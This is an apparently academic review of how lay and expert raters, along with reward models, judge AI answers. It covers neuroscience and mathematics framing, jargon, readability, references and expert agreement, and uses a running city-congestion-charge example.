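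Regardless of the exception, this ordering of the sciences can't predict whether raters will prefer an economist's answer or a sociologist's. Economics, sociology and political science all count as social science, so they rank together at the top. An economist's answer about the city charge is no more reductive in this sense than a sociologist's, even if it looks more technical. The ordering doesn't include engineering or law.

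### Is it prestige?

Perhaps people defer to fields they respect. Hopkins and colleagues asked participants to rate eight disciplines from 1 to 10 on scientific rigour, on the gap in knowledge between a novice and an expert, and on prestige in society. They added the three ratings into a score out of 30. Neuroscience ranked first, followed in order by physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and social science. Every step in the ranking was statistically significant.

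The social science score was an average of sociology, economics and political science. Hopkins and colleagues combined them because people who rated one highly tended to rate the others highly too. That could be true even if everyone rated economics well above sociology, so the published ranking doesn't show how the three fields compare, which would be the most useful comparison for judging AI answers to policy questions.

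Prestige also accounts for the ratings of explanations rather poorly. Psychology ranked above social science in prestige, but adding psychology to social science explanations lowered their scores. Biology ranked below neuroscience, but adding biology to neuroscience explanations raised their scores slightly. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested prestige more directly by adding irrelevant material from prestigious "hard" sciences to psychological explanations. This material had less effect on ratings than neuroscience did. They argue that people believe the brain is the best explanation for anything the mind does, so mentioning the brain sounds like an answer, while mentioning chemistry does not.

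Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, showed participants no explanations. Their 82 participants read findings from five sciences, each ending in a question, and chose which of six methods could help to answer it. There was one method for each science in the ordering, from analysing atomic structure to analysing society-level statistics. Participants could pick as many as they liked and then had to name the best.

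When asked for the best method, participants chose the finding's own science 58% of the time, a more basic science 39% and a higher-level science 3%. Those who chose a more basic science usually went only one level down, and few thought physics was the best way to study the mind. People who rated a science as more prestigious were no more likely to choose its methods. These choices seem to reflect a sensible understanding of how scientists divide up their work, and they are hard to reconcile with a general awe of technical fields.

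Some of the results are less reassuring for institutional analysis. Participants named society-level statistics as the best method 11% of the time, compared with 30% for analysing neural activity. Each science supplied about a fifth of the findings, so always matching the method to the science would have meant choosing society-level statistics about 20% of the time. Participants were also less likely than average to choose the matching method when the finding came from social science. They hardly ever chose a method from a higher level than the finding, such as society-level statistics for a question about individual behaviour.

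"Society-level statistics" is a narrow description of social science that leaves out most of what an institutional analyst does, such as reading laws or interviewing officials. Weisberg and colleagues also note that people usually see finished explanations rather than choose among methods, which makes the ratings in the earlier experiment more realistic. People who rate AI answers also judge finished text. The choice of methods may be better evidence of what people think to ask an AI model for.

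### An equation about nothing

Mathematics matches the economist's advantage better than neuroscience does. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson recruited 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk who all said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports. They read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white Americans.

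For each participant, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence, which announced a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and gave this equation:

$$T_{PP} = T_0 - fT_0d_f^2 - fT_Pd_f$$

Eriksson adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. Half the participants saw the equation in the foraging abstract and half saw it in the criminal records abstract, so a general preference for one paper would cancel out.

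| Field of degree | Participants | Points added by the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | -1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gain was statistically significant overall, for the humanities and social science group, and for the "other" group. For graduates in mathematics, science and technology it was indistinguishable from zero, so they neither rewarded nor penalised the nonsense. The effect was at least as large among participants who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

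Comparison fluency can't explain this, because nobody could use the equation to compare anything. More likely, people who couldn't check the mathematics took it as a sign of good research. Chang and colleagues left a similar possibility untested in their work on numbers, and Eriksson's result makes it more plausible.

However, Eriksson didn't test an extra sentence without an equation. The sentence he used made the abstract longer and also told readers that the researchers had built a model, so someone who trusted the abstract might reasonably have given them credit for the additional work. Eriksson also points out that the groups may differ in something other than mathematical training.

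One of the abstracts covered research on how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers, which is close to a distributive analysis. The equation gave about the same advantage whichever abstract it appeared in. So a preference for mathematics, like a preference for numbers, doesn't necessarily put distributive analysis at a disadvantage.

### Attempts to repeat the results

There is far more evidence on neuroscience than on any other science. *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. On average, adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation raised its rating by 0.25 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an explanation with neuroscience would be higher than one of an explanation without it about 57% of the time.

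The effect varies widely between experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin's prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new experiment would fall, runs from -0.22 to 0.72. Some small studies with disappointing results also seem to have gone unpublished, which would mean the true average is lower. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the estimated average to 0.20.

Much of the variation depends on what the researchers asked. Adding neuroscience raised people's ratings of how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well they understood it, by 0.28 standard deviations, but raised their agreement with the text by only 0.09. Choosing the better of two AI answers is more like the first kind of rating, while checking whether an answer is correct is closer to the second. The effect was also stronger in experiments where each person saw material both with and without neuroscience,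 which is a reason to expect a larger effect in pairwise comparisons than in single scores. Hopkins and colleagues showed each person only one kind, so their study may have understated the effect of a reductive sentence.

Väth and colleagues report two more tests. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen, in classes between 2008 and 2022, each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from -2 to +2. Adding neuroscience considerably lowered the good explanation's average rating, from 0.83 to 0.28, but barely changed the bad one's, from -0.04 to 0.07. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern stabilized only after about 400 students, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments with 80.

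Their online study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before collecting the data. It had 430 participants, well short of the 1,000 they wanted, who between them rated explanations of all 18 findings from the 2008 research. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less scientific education, and the benefit shrank as expertise rose. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that it disappeared somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience, and became a penalty above that. (Whether expertise protects people more generally is a question for the research on experts and novices.)

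Väth and colleagues were struck by how little the quality of an explanation affected its rating. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from -3 to +3, and some experienced academics gave high marks to explanations that only repeated the finding. Ratings also varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. Researchers who use only one or two topics can therefore easily mistake a quirk of the topic for a general preference, as could those who test disciplinary framing using only the city charge.

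The broader claim, that people prefer explanations from whichever science is more basic, has held up much less well. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce et al., 2023) collected 176 replications that graduate students carried out as coursework. One of them repeated the experiment on reductive explanations and found no significant effect (*p* = 0.376), according to *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. But the students also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (*p* = 0.062). An experiment that can't clearly detect the effect of quality has little chance of detecting one about a sixth as large, so this failure is only weak evidence against the claim.

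The results in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) are harder to dismiss. The three preregistered online experiments used materials and procedures similar or identical to those of the original study, and none found the effect. An earlier conference summary of the research, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), adds that it made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or whether participants were liberal or conservative. This matters because many of the questions on which disciplines disagree are political.

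Wilson and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. Readers may have grown tired of hearing that things "literally change your brain", but Bennett and McLaughlin estimated that the neuroscience effect has declined by about 0.01 standard deviations a year since 2008, which they couldn't distinguish from no decline. It seems more likely that the general effect was small or absent from the start, because the original estimate was barely significant and the effect was clear only in psychology.

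People without much scientific training probably find a psychological explanation somewhat more satisfying when it mentions the brain, but there is little reason to believe that they prefer explanations from more basic sciences in general. The effect of the nonsense equation is plausible and fits the idea that people are impressed by what they can't check, but one experiment with 200 people is not enough to say how large the effect is.

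### Two competent answers about the city charge

Even the neuroscience effect may be small when raters compare two competent answers from different disciplines, which is the comparison that matters most here. The bad explanations in these experiments explained nothing, so the results for good explanations are more relevant. Among the online workers, a reductive sentence added only 0.09 points to a good explanation, and the Göttingen students gave a good explanation lower marks when it came with brain scans. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues did find that neuroscience helped good explanations too, so the effect may not be zero, but none of these results suggests that it would often determine which of two sound analyses gets the higher mark.

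Technical framing could matter more when an answer is fluent but empty. Suppose an AI model answers that traffic jams happen because too many people drive at the same time, which is about as circular as the bad explanation of the curse of knowledge. If the answer adds that habits such as driving to work involve the basal ganglia, a structure deep in the brain, some raters may no longer notice that it explains nothing.

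An economist's answer may not get this advantage, since it doesn't usually mention the brain, but it may get the one that Eriksson found. A formula for how the number of drivers falls as the charge rises might impress raters who can't follow it. Unlike Eriksson's equation, though, the formula could be correct and relevant, so a rater who rewarded it would not necessarily be making a mistake. To find out whether raters can recognize a useful formula, a researcher would have to test the same answer once with a useful formula and once with a useless one, and check whether raters could tell the difference.

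The risk to institutional analysis is greatest when the question is about individuals. A natural answer to "Why do drivers oppose the charge?" is about how people react to losses, with or without a reference to the brain. The institutional answer, that drivers don't trust the city to spend the money on anything they will use, is a level above the question, and participants in the 2018 study almost never moved up a level when they chose the best method for a question. If the resident instead asks why the city has no charge, the institutional answer is on the same level as the question, and the evidence doesn't suggest that raters would prefer a more technical one.

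## Do raters of AI answers prefer technical, dense or familiar prose?

A reader can still follow the rest of a text that contains one irrelevant sentence about the brain or one meaningless equation, but an AI answer can be technical throughout, so that raters have to work through the terminology to understand it. Raters without specialist training seem to dislike that. They also respond to length, lists, references and careful reasoning, which are easy to confuse with technicality but don't all affect ratings in the same way.

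### Plain language against jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the effect of jargon directly. They had the model GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare AI models. GPT-4o also wrote counterfactual pairs of answers, one in specialist terms for technically proficient readers and the other in simple words for non-experts.

The judges were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They lived in the United States or Britain and had passed the site's test for AI rating work, so they resemble working raters more than psychology students do. Each judge chose an answer or declared a tie and had to explain the decision in writing.

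The majority preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, or 19 of the 91 with a clear winner. The four reward models in the study scored it higher in 47.5% of pairs on average, so they were nearly neutral on jargon, while people disliked it.

They also disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. To see how bad that is, suppose a reward model had picked the jargon version 47.5% of the time with no regard to which pairs people liked it in. The expected rate of disagreement would be

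$$0.209 \times (1-0.475) + 0.475 \times (1-0.209) \approx 0.49$$

So on jargon, a reward model's choice was no better than chance as a guide to what people preferred.

Majority votes overstate how much the judges agreed. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only about a third of the jargon pairs, so individual votes favoured plain language by roughly two to one, compared with four to one for majority votes. A developer who collects one judgement per pair would see the weaker preference.

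The test also compared two extremes, a version for experts and a version for non-experts, and most of the judges were presumably non-experts on most of the questions. It doesn't show how they would react to an otherwise plain answer that uses "net present value" once. The rewriting sometimes changed the claim, too. In the researchers' example about exercise, the benefit was a healthy body weight in the plain version and "BMI normalization" in the jargon version, which is not quite the same.

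People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, compared with 60.1% for the reward models. But GPT-4o had instructions to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so this is evidence that people dislike padding, not longer answers with more content. The reward models chose the version with more list structure in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so about as often. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, much more often than people did, but the comparison is weak because the three people who judged vagueness were the researchers themselves.

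### Who chose the jargon in the training data?

In the data that trained these reward models, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe those choices as human, but most of them weren't. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where the labels in the first version of the collection came from:

| What decided the winner | Pairs | Share |
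|---|---|---|
| Another reward model | 59,539 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10.4% |
| People's ratings of helpfulness | 7,221 | 8.8% |
| A rule to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones | 6,709 | 8.2% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the second version, which has about 5,000 fewer pairs, all removed from the part that a reward model had labelled. If their sample of 2,500 pairs was random, only about 230 reflected a person's view of which answer was more helpful. The 54.4% therefore mostly reflects machine judgments. Liu and colleagues noticed that the reward model often scored a small model's answers above those of much larger ones, and they subtracted points by hand to compensate.

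The questions differed too. Half of the pairs that the reward model labelled are mathematics, and another 14% are coding. A correct proof almost always needs technical terms, so a judge that rewards correct answers may reward jargon by accident.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the two results also differ because rewriting isolates a feature and makes it more noticeable to judges, while in ordinary data jargon comes mixed with other qualities. This is probably part of the explanation, but the judges, questions and texts differed too, so nobody can tell how large a part. The contrast doesn't show that people like jargon in natural answers and dislike it in controlled ones.

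*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces successors to these reward models, trained on 26 million curated pairs, and reports that they resist style biases well. The finding that jargon makes little difference to scores may therefore not hold for newer models.

### Does difficult prose impress people?

Psychologists would explain the preference for plain answers by processing fluency, which is how easy it is, and feels, to take in information. Short words, clear print and familiarity all increase it. (Comparison fluency, from the experiments on numbers, is how easy it is to judge a difference.) Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, cites earlier experiments in which people judged easily processed statements more likely to be true and liked easily processed things more. Readers may judge an argument by how easily it reads because its quality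 is hard to assess.

Difficult prose could also plausibly earn higher ratings. If readers assume that writers put things as simply as they can, difficult prose suggests difficult ideas. Readers who have struggled through a text may also want to believe that it was worth the effort. In Oppenheimer's survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% said they had used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. The opinion piece *academic jibberish* uses anecdotes to argue that clear work carries a risk because more people understand it well enough to criticise it. The same could happen with AI answers, since raters can only mark down mistakes they notice.

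Oppenheimer ran five experiments with Stanford students. The first row of the table shows confidence in admitting the writer to graduate school, on a scale from -7 to 7. The other rows show ratings of the author's intelligence, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Text and change | Students | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission essays, long synonyms | 71 | 0.67 | -2.1 |
| Descartes, two translations, author named | 39, with the next row | 6.5 | 5.6 |
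| Descartes, two translations, author not named | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract, short synonyms | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Admission essay, awkward font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Admission essay, faded print | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

For the first experiment, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Ill-fitting synonyms alone could have made the essays worse, so he reversed the procedure for the sociology abstract, replacing long words with short ones. These substitutions were just as mechanical, but they raised the author's rating. The abstract came from a dissertation that used institutional analysis to study American Protestant denominations, so plainer wording can help that kind of work.

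The faded print reversed the effect. Readers could see that the printer was to blame, and they apparently overcorrected in the author's favour. Jargon is part of the answer itself, so raters have no outside cause to blame for it.

Oppenheimer overstates the effect of needless complexity when he calls it "extremely robust". By the usual two-sided tests, the main results of the first four experiments have *p*-values between about 0.05 and 0.10. Four results in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, but selective reporting also tends to produce runs of borderline results from small samples. Another limitation is that the participants were judging authors, not the usefulness of answers. Oppenheimer also expects that experts would find their own field's jargon easy to read and might take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider.

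Eriksson's nonsense equation looks like a counterexample because it raised ratings, but readers could skip it and still understand the rest of the abstract. Perhaps incomprehensible material impresses people in small amounts but annoys them in large ones. An experiment that varied the amount could test this.

### Research reports with fewer of the required points

Longer texts also raise the question of what an answer leaves out. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's entries in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluation, in which AI systems searched a large document collection and wrote reports of up to 1,024 words with references. Human assessors compared reports side by side, including those from two of the team's systems. One used GLM-5, a model anyone can download, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

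In the first batch of 17 topics, the GLM-5 system did better with assessors on 13, a statistically significant result (*p* = 0.006). Yet on average its reports covered fewer of the points that a good report should contain:

| Average over 17 topics | GLM-5 | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Vital points covered | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| All points covered | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Words | 805 | 951 |
| Words per sentence | 21.8 | 34.9 |
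| Reading grade | 15.7 | 22.2 |
| References | 16.6 | 28.9 |

The gap in coverage is modest on average but large on some topics. For a question about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered a quarter of the vital points and the GPT-5.6-Sol report covered three quarters. The GLM-5 report still won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while the GPT-5.6-Sol report won six, tied two and lost six.

It is tempting to credit readability. The reading grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs, using the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

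$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The difference of 13.1 words per sentence accounts for about 5.1 of the 6.5 grades between the systems. The gap therefore mainly reflects sentence length and is weak evidence of any difference in technical vocabulary.

Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the GLM-5 system won by more on topics where its readability advantage was larger, and found no reliable link (a correlation of 0.27, *p* = 0.30). Length didn't predict the size of the preference either (-0.15, *p* = 0.56). With 17 topics, a correlation had to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so these tests could easily have missed a real effect. Because the GLM-5 report was easier to read on every topic and shorter on 15 of them, the effects of readability and length can't be separated from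 those of other differences between the systems, such as tone, structure or how they handled uncertainty.

Coverage is also an imperfect measure. A language model judged whether each report fully stated each point and gave no credit for partial statements. Longer reports tended to score higher, so some of the GPT-5.6-Sol system's advantage may have come from length.

In a second batch of 25 topics the preference reversed, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). These assessors had listed facts from the source documents before comparing the reports, which may have drawn their attention to what was missing. But the topics were also different, and the GLM-5 system fell further behind on coverage, with 55.0% of the vital points against 68.4%. On one topic its software treated a single corrected sentence as the whole report, which then lost all eight of its comparisons.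 Given these other differences, the reversal is only a reason to test whether preparation changes what raters reward.

### Text can feel easy without scoring as easy

Readability scores can also differ from readers' judgments. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025), 99 American readers read pairs of articles that debunked false claims about the pandemic. Professional fact-checkers had written one article in each pair and a language model the other, but the readers didn't know AI was involved. About 62% preferred the AI articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness, even though readability formulas rated the AI text as more complex. Readers mentioned the AI text's structure, clear language and neutral tone.

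The articles in each pair were of similar length, which removes length as a confound. But Zhou and colleagues used only human fact-checks of 250 to 400 words, while the average in the full collection was 765. Some of the shorter ones may have had unusually little detail, which would have favored the AI articles on completeness.

Specialists may not mind longer words either. In a pilot study by Miletić and Falk (2026), *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, 20 experts in language technology compared passages from research papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. Polished text tends to have longer and more complex words, but the experts found it easier to understand and more exciting overall. Polishing changes more than word length, so the result doesn't show that they liked the longer words.

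In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026), readers from other sciences and engineering found simplified summaries of computer science papers easier to understand than the originals in 73 of 92 judgements. When asked which version sounded more natural, they called it a tie in 42 judgements, and one reader complained that some plain substitutes seemed awkward beside standard academic English. Im and Färber also found that replacing a term such as "NP-hard" with a general phrase could make a summary less precise. They did not ask which summary was better overall, so a rater who cared about precision might still have chosen the original.

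### References, density and reasoning

Raters sometimes take density as a good sign. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators assessed chatbot answers over three rounds and tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or didn't work. Gemini answered a question about the rights of delayed bus passengers with 1,551 words, four times as many as the shortest answer, and the evaluators seldom objected to such excess. They also struggled to keep criteria separate, for instance marking an answer down for correctness when their complaint was about depth.

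This evidence is suggestive at most, because all three evaluators belonged to the research team and the conclusions rest on the team's reading of scores and comments. No test varied density or references alone. Still, the evidence seems to conflict with the research reports, where the system with 29 references lost to the one with 17.

The way answers were presented may explain the difference. Oliveira and colleagues had their evaluators assess each answer separately, and a rater who sees only one answer may take length and references as proof of effort. A rater comparing two reports side by side can see that one makes the same case in fewer words. Another possible explanation is that references help only up to a point, and that both research reports were well past it. Neither explanation has direct support, but an experiment could test them by showing the same answers singly to one group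 and in pairs to another.

Far more data supports a preference for careful reasoning. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed 7,960 conversations in which 1,394 people from 74 countries scored two to four competing replies. They used software to estimate the probability that each reply showed various qualities. The best predictor of a high score was a combination of reasoning (specific, well-argued points) and nuance (several points of view in an attempt to give a full picture).

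The coefficient for the combined measure was 1.036, so a rise of 0.1 on its scale from 0 to 1 multiplied a reply's odds of getting the top score by

$$e^{0.1 \times 1.036} \approx 1.11$$

That is an increase of about 11%. Calculated the same way, the increase was about 8% in conversations on any subject, 14% in those about the person's values and 16% in those about controversial topics. Kyrychenko and colleagues report 18% instead of 11%, but they divided the effect of the whole scale by ten, which overstates the effect of a small step.

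This result is the most encouraging one for distributive analysis, because an answer that explains how a policy looks to both winners and losers should count as nuanced. But it is a correlation, and the analysis didn't adjust for length, even though longer replies have more room for arguments and viewpoints. People who wanted AI to reflect their own values also gave less weight to reasoning and nuance.

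Replies that told a personal story scored lower, perhaps because personal experience seems false coming from an AI model. This doesn't contradict the research on the power of stories about victims, because the software detected personal experience offered as support for a claim.

### Rewording the answers about the city charge

When lay raters compare answers side by side, they reward plain wording and visible structure and penalise padding. When they score an answer on its own, they may reward density and references. In conversations about contested subjects, they seem to reward answers that present several points of view. Experiments support the first finding, while the other two rest on a small qualitative study and a correlation.

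None of this gives one discipline a permanent advantage. Lay raters will probably give lower scores to an economist who writes "deadweight loss", a lawyer who writes "state preemption" or a sociologist who writes "spatial stratification". All three can say the same thing in ordinary words, though with some loss of precision.

Raters could still prefer a cost-benefit answer because its terms are more familiar. Most people have seen "costs" and "benefits" many times, but fewer have seen "enabling legislation". An institutional answer about the charge may also need to introduce the council, the state and the law that connects them before making its point, and a rater in a hurry could mistake this necessary explanation for padding. A cost-benefit answer can state its conclusion in one line, so raters might favor it for being easy to read as well as for including a number.

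## Do experts judge framings differently from novices?

Hiring specialists as raters might correct for the preferences of lay raters. For example, a rater who already knows how a city council and a state share power over roads is unlikely to mistake an explanation of that arrangement for padding. Whether hiring specialists works depends on what they notice in a text that other people miss, and on whether specialists from different fields notice the same things.

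### Sorting physics problems

The classic evidence comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight doctoral students and to eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without pencil and paper, so that participants had to sort the problems without actually solving them.

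Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The novices sorted problems by surface features, such as the objects in a problem or the physics terms it used. All eight novices put together two problems about spinning disks, and seven put together two about blocks on ramps. The experts sorted problems by the physical law that governs the solution. Six of the eight experts paired two very different-looking problems because conservation of energy solves both. The experts took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with about 30 for the novices.

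Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems so that those with similar objects required different laws. Two of them described energy but had to be solved using conservation of momentum, and a student who had taken one mechanics course labelled both "Conservation of Energy". A physics professor's groups matched the researchers' own scheme for all but one problem. A fourth-year physics student fell in between, sorting partly by law and partly by the objects involved.

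The difference between experts and novices may be less sharp than these results suggest, since 16 people are too few to show how much ordinary students vary. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task in three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. Their companion paper, *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, reports findings that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues.

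If the pattern holds for raters, novices will judge an answer by its topic and vocabulary, while specialists will judge it by its reasoning. Suppose an answer about the city charge has the heading "Is it fair?" and mentions equity four times, but its only finding is a net gain of $20 million. A novice may mistake it for a distributive analysis, as the student mistook a momentum problem for an energy problem. An economist should notice that it never identifies who gains and who loses.

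However, physicists agree on which law solves a textbook problem, while experts have no such agreement on policy questions. An economist may think the city's traffic is bad because nobody pays for road space. A lawyer may ask who has the authority to charge drivers, and a sociologist may see unequal access to jobs. All three have looked past the surface, but they have found different principles. The physics research therefore gives reason to expect experts to be harder to fool, but not to expect experts from different fields to agree.

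An experiment on Soviet farming is closer to policy analysis. As Schunn and Anderson summarise it, Voss and colleagues (1983) asked people how they would increase crop production if they were in charge of it. Political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, whether or not they specialised in the Soviet Union. Chemistry professors and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy spent little time on this. Apparently, expertise carried over between regions but not from chemistry to politics. An institutional analysis is largely an account of what the problem is, so political scientists may value one more than chemists do. But Voss and colleagues studied how people solve a problem, and people may use other standards when they rate someone else's solution.

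### Trained writers and general readers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) directly compares expert and lay ratings of AI literary prose. The experts were 28 writers, 27 of whom had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing. The writers and three language models followed the same instructions to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The writers, who never judged their own work, and 131 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which came from AI.

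The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay readers did in 44.0%. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After that, both groups preferred the AI text, the experts in 62.2% of pairs and the lay readers in 68.9%.

These figures are majority votes of three experts or five lay readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, analysed 10,920 individual judgements, with 516 general readers. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If a reader chooses the AI passage with probability *p*, the ratio is

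$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

For prompted text, the odds ratio on writing quality was 0.13 for trained writers and 1.82 for general readers. Solving for *p* gives the two approximate figures in this table:

| Share choosing the AI text for quality | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three trained writers | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Majority of five general readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |
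| One trained writer | about 27% | 58% |
| One general reader | about 57% | 70% |

A developer who hired one trained writer per pair would therefore see a weaker preference for human text than 82.7%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between experts and lay readers after fine-tuning, but they had only 90 pairs. In the larger analysis, which used individual judgements, the gap between 58% and 70% was clearly significant.

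The two groups gave different reasons. Lay readers tended to praise text that "flows well" or is easier to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for very long sentences. Experts wrote more, averaging 126 words to the lay readers' 79, and pointed to the narrator's perspective, the imagery and particular lines.

Even so, experts relied partly on surface signs. The more confidently a detection program identified a prompted passage as AI, the less the trained writers liked it, and features of style, especially clichés, accounted for 16.4% of that link. Fine-tuning removed most of these signs, and the experts then preferred the AI text. The fine-tuned text may have been better, or the experts may have been using clichés as a shortcut, and no independent measure of literary quality can settle which. One writer, on learning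 that the passages they had preferred came from AI, said they had been "looking primarily for just readability", so a writer's training doesn't remove the appeal of an easy text.

These results apply only partly to policy analysis. Writers and models worked from the same detailed description of what each passage should contain, so the judges were comparing presentation. The experiment shows that specialists and lay readers can reach opposite judgments about how a text reads, but not whether specialists would give more weight to the people a city charge makes worse off.

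The experts' shared taste may also come from shared training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe how American writing programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades. Writers who trained under the earlier slogan might have agreed just as closely but preferred different passages.

### How far do experts agree?

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

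$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, Chakrabarty and colleagues report agreement among trained writers of 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers. This seems to strongly favor expert judges for these texts, but the advantage doesn't hold for every kind of text.

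*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) includes a small test with research reports that AI systems had produced. Five experts compared each of 10 pairs, and any two of them agreed 58% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.58-0.50}{1-0.50} = 0.16$$

That figure is much closer to the one for general readers of fiction than to the one for trained writers. An LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and with the expert majority on 8 of the 10 pairs. If each expert's verdict is partly noise, a judge that follows the average view will agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another, even if it knows no more than they do. All of these figures are rough because they come from 50 judgements.

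Experts may also disagree with their own earlier scores. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine professionals who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. When the experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The changes were small, and these percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are only weak evidence that experts' standards change over time.

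Matching scores can also hide disagreement. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, three evaluators gave the same score to a chatbot's answer about whether Portuguese law bans AI in public schools. One thought the answer was out of date, another that it was incomplete, and the third that it was off topic.

A degree in a broadly relevant field is not enough to make someone an expert rater. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues analysed ratings from 72 people with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, who judged the originality of solutions to practical problems such as traffic congestion. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.44 with reference scores from raters with engineering training. Some participants first saw three solutions with scores attached, which changed how they judged originality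 without making them significantly more accurate (0.47). Their originality scores became less closely linked to a solution's distance from everyday ideas.

### What do experts check?

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists and engineers judge AI answers about their own papers. The experts thought aloud as they read, compared the answers with the papers, and paid close attention to numbers, tables, figures and mathematics. Most also preferred answers that stated what the AI couldn't establish over answers that contained guesses.

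The experts' knowledge helped them catch plausible-sounding mistakes. When one expert asked what a diffractive optic is, the model answered that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. These are all real optical processes, but the expert pointed out that the device works by diffraction, as its name suggests. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is old and small by current standards. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard for a non-specialist to spot.

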